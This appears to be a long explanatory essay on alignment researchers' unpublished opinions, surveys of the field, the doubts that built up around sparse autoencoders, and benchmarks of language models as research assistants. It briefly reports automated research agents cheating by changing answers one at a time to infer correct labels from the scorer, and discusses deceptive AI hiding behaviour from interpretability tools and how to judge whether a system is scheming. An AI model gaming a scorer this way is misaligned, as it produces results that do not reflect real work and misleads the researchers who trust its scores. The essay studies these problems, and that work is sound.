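A very good predictor of results could still be a poor guide to what researchers think. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the majority of the NLP researchers picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs. A perfect predictor would have disagreed with the majority on the other 23, so its answers would have matched the researchers' preferences slightly less often than chance.

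## What alignment researchers think and have not published

When a researcher cites a paper politely but doesn't mention their doubts about it, often the only way to learn of those doubts is to ask. Several groups have asked researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to check that they do. Alignment researchers publish a lot of informal argument, but many of their important experiments take place inside a few companies.

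### Where the field writes and talks

Alignment researchers write papers, but they also argue on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can read the posts and comments. Company teams also put unfinished work on their blogs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), by the team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, included points the team was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The team still publishes such points, and in *Circuits Updates* (2026) it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Collins spent decades among physicists to hear this kind of talk, but a language model can learn some of Anthropic's from the web.

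Other conversations stay among people who know one another. According to *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), researchers with sensitive work share Google Docs through informal networks, which newcomers find hard to enter. People also talk over lunch at the companies and in offices shared by several alignment groups.

AI companies control most of what outsiders learn about their newest models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) acknowledges at the start that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models, but the public version is redacted and identifies one model only as "Model 2".

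For its 2025 *Shallow review* of technical AI safety, the consultancy Arb Research processed every alignment paper on arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, organised about 800 links and spent around two hours on each entry. It used only public information and left out what it calls "gdoc samizdat", after the banned writing that Soviet readers copied and passed around by hand. The team tried to include early, hard-to-describe work but says it mostly failed, and captured problems that people can already write papers about. One stated purpose of the review is to help readers find people to talk to "for actual information".

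The entry on OpenAI lists its safety teams and 17 of the people involved. It gives "None" under "public alignment agenda" and notes that one researcher, Boaz Barak, offers personal views. So a reader has to guess what OpenAI's alignment researchers collectively plan to do.

### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about the overall risk from AI and how to reduce it. The interviewer had considered learning experts' views from the literature, but many of those views existed "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". The interviewer asked the experts to give their own views instead of deferring to others.

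Seven of the researchers roughly agreed that the first human-level AI would be a scaled-up version of the language models of the time, with some adjustments, and four roughly disagreed. Adam Gleave, one of the four, said developers might run out of training data first. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected the first general system to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and wondered whether people were now making the same mistake about language models.

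Respondents most often described an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) as an AI with the wrong goals taking control. Seven respondents accepted this account to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. Four expected AI progress to become extremely fast once AI systems could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. The interviewer had expected less opposition to such standard views and concluded that the field "seems more split on many important questions" than outsiders may infer.

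These counts don't add up to 17 because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics, so someone who isn't among the seven who accepted the takeover story may not have discussed it. The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would make any field look more divided than it is. On the other hand, everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample left out the people most likely to reject the standard views entirely.

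The most obvious gap was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest and most influential organisations. The interviewer approached some of its staff, but none were available. Many respondents criticised MIRI, so the published interviews contain complaints about it but little of its side. A model trained on them would learn more about other people's views of MIRI than about the views of its staff.

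### What researchers guessed about one another

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), by the company AE Studio, reports on a metasurvey of about 125 alignment researchers, similar to those of philosophers and NLP researchers. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and then the same statements beginning "I think the community believes".

The alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, within five years, but they guessed that the community did. They also wrongly guessed that their colleagues saw alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable. Most disagreed that researchers should avoid any alignment work that might advance AI's capabilities.

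The researchers accurately guessed which research directions their colleagues found promising. They correctly ranked model evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) above more theoretical work. They may have judged opinion by what they could see, since a field's papers and job advertisements show which directions its members favour. Private estimates of when AGI will arrive are harder to see, and a few people who expect it soon may write much of what others read. AE Studio didn't test either explanation.

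In a parallel survey, about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a cause but guessed that others would rate it 4.43. AE Studio notes that funding for different causes matched the guesses better than it matched people's actual opinions. People may have looked at what the large funders supported and assumed that most members agreed.

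The researchers also thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives, and that existing projects left many plausible approaches untried. AE Studio had a stake in the second answer, since it works on neglected approaches, but it published the anonymised data and analysis code.

AE Studio recruited nearly all the survey's respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so researchers who avoid those forums had little chance of taking part. Only about 40% of the alignment respondents had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an organisation. The accuracy of the guesses may therefore reflect how well newcomers know the field. The opinions about AGI are also nearly three years old.

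### The newest surveys and who answered them

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. For *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026), it put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who answered privately, and then opened 15 polls to everyone on the Effective Altruism Forum. The polls drew 1,444 votes, or about 96 per question, and many people presumably voted on more than one question.

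On the forum, 84% of voters thought deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average agreement was only 0.4 on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement), and some panellists said it would depend on how developers trained the system. Someone who read only the forum would have seen much more confidence in this claim than the panel had.

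The panel and the forum differed most over s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. When CaML asked whether more work on s-risks from AI was more important than more work on existential risks, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. Howie Lempel objected in a comment that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and that at least two others focused on suffering. Lempel didn't think anybody would say that nearly half of the field's core researchers worked on such subjects. CaML replied that this was fair, and that it had wanted people who had thought deeply about these questions.

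A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the seven panellists Lempel described averaged +4 on the s-risk question and the other seven averaged −1.6, the panel's average would be +1.2, which is the published figure. If people like the first seven made up a tenth of the field, the field's average would be

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1.6) = −1.04

which is close to the forum's result. The group averages are invented, but they show that the panel and the forum could differ this much just because of who was on the panel.

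Another 2026 survey drew a similar complaint. In February the organisers of a small conference for leaders in existential risk work polled the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Forty-three wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, recommended memos promoting this concern, and then polled them, and guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

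These objections to the surveys' samples are also useful evidence of opinion. They appear below the surveys on the same public pages, so a model trained on those pages can learn both how respondents answered and that insiders distrust the sample. In most fields, researchers would make this criticism in private conversation or anonymous reviews. But the commenters could not say how a representative sample would have answered, because nobody has a list of all alignment researchers to draw one from.

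### Reasons for keeping work private

Some alignment research could cause harm if it became public. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* gives the hypothetical example of an independent researcher who finds a trick that makes models behave better but also makes them learn much faster. Sharing the trick might help other alignment researchers, but it would also help anyone racing to build more powerful AI. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default. Nate Soares, who announced the policy, wrote that "researchers shouldn't have walls inside their minds". People who don't expect to publish an idea can think it through without first worrying about who might misuse it.

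The same post proposed a private hub where researchers could submit sensitive work and a few trusted people would connect those working on related problems. Its author then contacted a number of people in the field, who thought the hub might be useful but weren't enthusiastic about running it. The author also came to expect that large organisations would share only what they would also publish. The author says they dropped a few lines of research because they might be dangerous, so even private documents would not show what that work would have found.

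One reason for secrecy is specific to AI research. Commenters on the proposal worried that future systems would learn about researchers' safety measures from the internet and then get around them. The researcher Alex Turner has raised a different concern, which he calls self-fulfilling misalignment: a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly may become more likely to behave that way. People who act on either concern deliberately keep text away from language models. Nobody has measured how much they withhold. Developers can also filter such text out of the training data while leaving it on the web.

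*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects accounts from current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Its author is confident that these companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. A company might want to keep a method from its competitors, or avoid criticism for not using a safety technique it found too expensive. The author thinks most of the unpublished work probably stays internal for duller reasons, because writing a good paper takes time and a small improvement to an existing method may not seem worth the effort.

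The evidence about individual companies is mostly anecdotal and conflicting. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both statements can be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical dangers such as hate speech and self-harm than on existential ones. But Steven Adler, another former employee, described pushback in several projects against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that colleagues attempting the same work might feel more pressure.

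The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, described a more relaxed approach. One said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are a few people's impressions of large organisations, and those who still work there have reasons to be tactful.

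The reasons for not publishing distort the record in different ways. A lack of time may affect all kinds of results equally, which leaves the record incomplete but not biased. But a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution, which would make a company's safety problems look more solved than they are. Researchers outside the company could not tell from its papers how one-sided they were.

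Research also spreads without being published. Another former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that this may help companies located near one another. If so, researchers who share offices and friends with company staff would know things that a diligent reader elsewhere doesn't.

### Sparse autoencoders, from excitement to doubt

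The history of one method shows how soon a change of opinion among alignment researchers reaches the public record. At each step of its work, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts:

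x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, and each d is a pattern that ideally corresponds to one concept. The number f in front of it is how strongly that concept is present. In a common version, training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where no f can be negative. The second term penalises the SAE for using many concepts at once, so most of the f values end up at zero. A larger λ gives a shorter and more readable list but usually a less accurate one.

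Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, published early papers applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls how excited interpretability researchers were over the next year. Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude with the concept for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, and the model talked about the bridge constantly.

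A serious weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was already public in 2024. One way to test an SAE is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a 2024 paper in which Gao and colleagues found that doing this to GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

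In a short LessWrong post, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that the best SAEs typically did this much damage or more, and that many people outside interpretability didn't realise it. Bushnaq suspected that the usual way of reporting results was part of the reason. Researchers often gave the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (loss with activations removed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activations removed − original loss)

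Loss is the average pretraining penalty, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. Suppose the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and removing the activations altogether raises it to 13. The share recovered is 10/11, or 91%. But the probability the model typically gives the correct next token has fallen from e⁻², about 14%, to e⁻³, about 5%, which is a huge loss of ability for a language model.

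Gao replied that this was basically right. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed too, but thought that the damage was hard to convert into computing power and that SAEs could still be useful. So several specialists publicly acknowledged the problem in 2024, but someone who read only the headline percentages in papers could easily have missed it.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

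In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests from users, comparing them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples. They wanted to know how well each method handled requests unlike those in its training data, including ones disguised with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

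The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single SAE concept couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier could have relied on these differences instead of detecting harm, so the team removed them before the comparison. Smith and colleagues admit that this may have been slightly unfair to the SAEs, since the probe benefited from the cleaning. They didn't think their own experiment was enough to justify a change of direction. But several other groups had recently reported disappointing results on other tasks, and the combined evidence persuaded the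 team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

The team released all this as informal notes because it didn't think the material suited a paper. agarriga says the announcement seems to have been the turning point in opinion about SAEs. A model trained only on papers might have learned the other groups' results, but it would have missed a leading team's post explaining what it concluded from them.

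Opinions could also change between a forum post and the paper that followed it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had posted early results on SAE classifiers called their new paper "substantially more negative". In difficult conditions, the classifiers did not consistently beat simpler methods. Someone who read the early post but missed the paper a few months later would have had too favourable an impression of them.

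### Whether researchers had private doubts earlier

The earliest clear doubts about SAEs in these documents are Gao's published measurement and Bushnaq's post, both of which were public. agarriga describes people saying in conversation that SAEs don't work, but that was after Google DeepMind's announcement. The documents therefore don't support the claim that insiders privately gave up on SAEs while their papers kept praising them. Some researchers may well have had private doubts in 2023, but nobody seems to have recorded them at the time.

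The documents do show a delay between a team changing its mind and explaining the change in full. In September 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a shift over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems. The March post had already announced part of this shift.

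Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that the team increasingly had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour by Claude. Outsiders who relied on official statements could have been almost a year behind, and a language model would be further behind because of its training cutoff.

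The change at Anthropic was not a rejection of SAEs. In June 2026, researchers in the company's fellowship programme still called them "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's updates. Smith and colleagues had also said SAEs were not useless and that some people should keep working on them. "Interpretability researchers have given up on SAEs" would therefore be a bad summary of the field's view, though a model could easily produce it from the headlines.

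Specialists still disagree about what went wrong with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the known concepts in artificial data, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. agarriga thinks the pessimism has gone too far and that better engineering could fix many of the problems. In October 2026, Cammarata offered the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that made SAEs seem necessary, and that most individual neurons are understandable without them. These positions are public, but nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers to find out how many hold each.

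## Models as assistants in alignment research

Alignment researchers increasingly use language models to run experiments and suggest new ones. A model that has learned the field's papers but not researchers' private doubts should be much better at some of these tasks than at others. The lack of unpublished opinions probably matters most for judging which projects are worth starting, because researchers have to do that before they have any results.

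### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

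Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They worked alone at first, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and finally revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion:

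| Agreement with the other pair | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Researchers judging alone agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion by itself didn't help, since overall agreement was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Averaging a confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

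For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels on the remaining 92 pairs. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both.

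They tested 19 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, and the best of 19 independent coin-tossers would average about 60%. The models' answers aren't independent, so this comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to read much into the ranking. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between models and people, because a model as good as the researchers would almost never score as low as 60%.

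### Why the models scored lower

Some of the labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect judge would disagree with those. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that every researcher picks it with the same probability, a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a = 0.87. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then match 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% of them is picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, the real gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 23 points instead of 17, so noise in the labels hides part of it.

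The assumptions are crude, but another check also suggests that noise isn't the main problem. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the label, Fable 5 matched only 64% of the labels and Kimi K3 matched 57%.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the labels depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, researchers agreed with the labels about 70% of the time, and Fable 5 agreed 62%.

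Poor handling of the task explains more, at least for Fable 5. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. It changed Fable 5's by only about 4, so order can't have mattered much for that model, and Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders anyway.

When Fable 5 could see the questions that the proposals were meant to answer, it matched 69% of the labels on 74 pairs with different questions but only 31% on 18 pairs with the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did so when both proposals answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

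On the 74 pairs with different questions, other researchers agreed with 76% of the labels. Fable 5 was only 7 points behind them, but Opus 5 matched 52% of the labels and GPT-5.6 Sol 49%. Fixation on the question was therefore not the main reason those two models did worse.

Some models may have lacked information about what the researchers valued. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' marking guide and 60% with it. Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' novelty ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but at only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own. So the models could often identify the more novel proposal, which the researchers tended to prefer, but novelty had little influence on the models' own preferences. Their importance ratings closely matched their own preferences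 and had little relation to the researchers'.

If the models lacked knowledge of the researchers' priorities, examples of earlier judgements should have helped. With both the guide and examples, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models often derived simple rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The test therefore can't distinguish ignorance of the field's priorities from weak judgement in general.

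The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers could talk to a colleague before scoring, while each model answered alone. Opus 4.6 had also filtered the proposals for quality before any researcher saw them. That probably removed many weaknesses a model could easily detect, leaving differences that people were better placed to judge.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows what these ten researchers prefer, and they often disagreed. In a classification of 129 of their disagreements, 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different weights for importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17% of cases somebody had misread a proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work.

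Baig and colleagues had also run a more realistic test in December 2025. They chose two of 40 proposals from an earlier system and entered them in the fellowship programme's selection process, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One finished last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that either came from a model. Two proposals are too few to support a general conclusion, and the choice of those two also relied on human judgement.

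### Predicting the rest of a paper

Researchers also show their taste in the experiments they choose. In July 2026, an informal experiment tested whether models could "autocomplete" four recent alignment papers. Opus 4.8 split each paper into separate claims and removed all but the main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments at a time, and Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched the removed claims.

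Between them, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper, 11 of 12 from another and seven of nine from a third. They recovered only two of seven from the last, which was about models that behave badly only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of their training data. The five claims that no model recovered concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so without that instruction. Even after the experimenters revealed one of these claims, models seldom found any of the others.

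Many of the models' proposals for this paper looked like sensible research, and a published paper records only one of several good ways to continue. Most of this paper's authors had already written a well-known paper on the subject, so the link to inoculation prompting may have come from their own plans, which weren't evident from the main finding. Results varied more between papers than between models. When each model made 64 proposals, Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, recovered on average at least as many claims as Fable 5 from every paper.

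A critic questioned how the experimenters had checked for memorization. The experimenters had asked the models whether they recognized each paper, and reported that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had memorized one of them. But Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before that paper. The experimenters accepted that they had the dates wrong, and then asked models to guess each paper's authors from its title. No model named any author of the disputed paper.

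Three models named four of the hardest paper's five authors, presumably because their training data included the team's earlier work, but this didn't help them predict its experiments. Both sides thought memorization probably hadn't affected the results. The critic was more worried about the small number of papers and about whether different instructions would have improved the models' performance.

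Nobody seems to have published TASTE scores for models released after July 2026. Newer models have taken a related test that used NLP papers instead of alignment papers. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, read seven papers that were at most about two months old. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. Two of the judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were among the six models tested.

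The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that the reviewing models thought few researchers would propose. Across all the experiments, 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups. The experiment ranked first by the models that proposed them was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one they had written down first. Because the judges were models too, they may have shared the proposers' blind spots.

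### Research with a score

Models do much better when an experiment can show whether their idea works. *TasteVal* contains eight machine-learning tasks with measurable results. The model designs and interprets experiments, while a separate coding agent runs them, so programming skill affects the score less. The developers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempts, typically needing less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in TASTE, so some of the difference may reflect progress between models.

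When results can be measured, developers can train or select models on outcomes instead of people's opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* takes its training labels from public leaderboards. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run. This raised the agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729.

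Anthropic has applied the same approach to alignment. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Opus 4.6 an open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a small version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents aimed to increase

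gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

where the teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong one, and the best score is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap means a student score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using about 800 hours of combined agent time and $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent new methods and submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked.

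Some of the agents also cheated by changing one answer at a time and using the resulting scores to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The agents' best idea worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

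In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents proposed training methods and trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time to see how it scored. For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on one of the faults were given up to eight hours to develop an idea.

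The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which researchers had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

They also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. If researchers had valuable unwritten knowledge about these faults, we might expect their ideas to give the agents an advantage. But the faults were already well studied, and agents that can test many ideas may soon find what they would have learned from a good hint.

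Published knowledge seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% with the review. The researchers tried each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

### Projects that researchers have dropped

A newcomer who asks an assistant for a project usually has no such score to correct a bad suggestion. The assistant could recommend something that specialists have already given up on. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it is an easy mistake to make from published papers. Researchers who abandon a line of work often leave behind enthusiastic early papers and publish nothing more about it. A promising line that few people have explored also has few recent papers, so a model looking for gaps in the literature could confuse the two.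 In the spring of 2025, for example, a model trained mainly on papers might well have recommended sparse autoencoders just as a leading team was giving them lower priority.

Such a mistake does less harm if an experiment can expose it quickly. Suppose an assistant gives a method an 80% chance of working, while specialists who have privately tried it give it 20%. Suppose also that a failed experiment is four times as likely if the method doesn't work. The assistant's odds start at 4 to 1 in favour, fall to even after one failure and reach 1 to 4, the specialists' original estimate, after a second.

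Two experiments took Chen and colleagues' agents about an hour of training. Each proposal in TASTE described four months of work for one or two people, so learning the same lesson from two such projects would take eight months.

### Suggestions that repeat the literature

Assistants can also recommend a method mainly because many papers use it. For each fault, Chen and colleagues' agents tended to choose the most common approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

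On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimization once it scored better than the method they had started with. So the literature seems to have strongly influenced their first choice of method without determining their final one. An assistant that gives advice without testing it would stop at the first choice.

Chen and colleagues tried to push the agents away from the usual methods by rejecting proposals that another model rated as not novel enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so novelty didn't reliably improve results.

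Agents working in parallel may also need help to keep their approaches different. In the April study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs. Agents that were each given a different, loosely defined direction improved faster and finished with better results. But in the August study, giving five agents different human ideas didn't help. Those ideas were specific proposals, which may be less useful than broad areas to explore, though neither study tested this directly.

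Asking several assistants may add less variety than it appears to. On one paper in Kanke's study, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all put the same check first. Models also tend to lose minority views when they simulate researchers. If many newcomers followed the same advice, they would publish more work on the favoured method, and the next generation of models would learn from an even more one-sided literature. This feedback loop is plausible, but none of these studies ran long enough to show it.

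### Counting the same evidence more than once

An assistant can make a more serious mistake when it has to decide what many papers show together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. People or agents would combine this research into a single estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden aim. Even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, the combined estimate could be badly wrong.

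In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be too confident that the system isn't scheming, because a flaw in the theory would undermine all ten.

The arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and five reports support it. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the final odds are

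(1/4) × 3⁵ = 60.75

or a probability of 98%. If all five only repeat one original source, they count once, and the final odds are

(1/4) × 3 = 0.75

which is a probability of 43%. A reader who missed the connection would be nearly certain of a claim that is more likely to be false than true.

Reports can mislead in a similar way without copying one another. Suppose there is a probability s that an assumption behind all of them is wrong, and that in this case they would support the claim just as often if it were false. If the assumption is right, they are independent, as before. Then n supporting reports multiply the odds by

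1 / [s + (1 − s)/3ⁿ]

With a 20% chance of a bad assumption, five reports multiply the odds by about 4.9, which raises the probability to 55%. More reports can't raise the multiplier above 5 or the probability above 56%. Raising the probability further would require evidence about the assumption itself, or reports that don't depend on it.

Specialists often know that several papers rely on the same data, the same code or one person's hunch. Some of these connections appear in citations and acknowledgements, but others may be known only to the people involved. A model that lacks this information could treat the papers as independent evidence and give a claim too much weight, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

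Bowkis and colleagues list several sources of correlation. Papers share methods and assumptions, and human reviewers share biases. AI agents add another source because they may share training data, training methods and even weights. Some connections are hard to see by comparing papers two at a time. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but everyone would then have to trust the agent's choice.

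Human researchers also make mistakes when combining related evidence, and they read the same literature. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, partly because agents can produce far more papers than people can carefully review. They are arguing about future systems and do not measure how badly today's models combine related evidence. They propose testing this on sets of related events whose outcomes are already known.

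### When independence helps

An assistant that doesn't know what specialists think may be better able to find their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. They abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An assistant that reproduced the views of physicists in 1880 would have repeated this error.

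In the more recent April study, Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected them to fail. If the agents had perfectly predicted the researchers' opinions and followed them, they would probably have avoided those directions.

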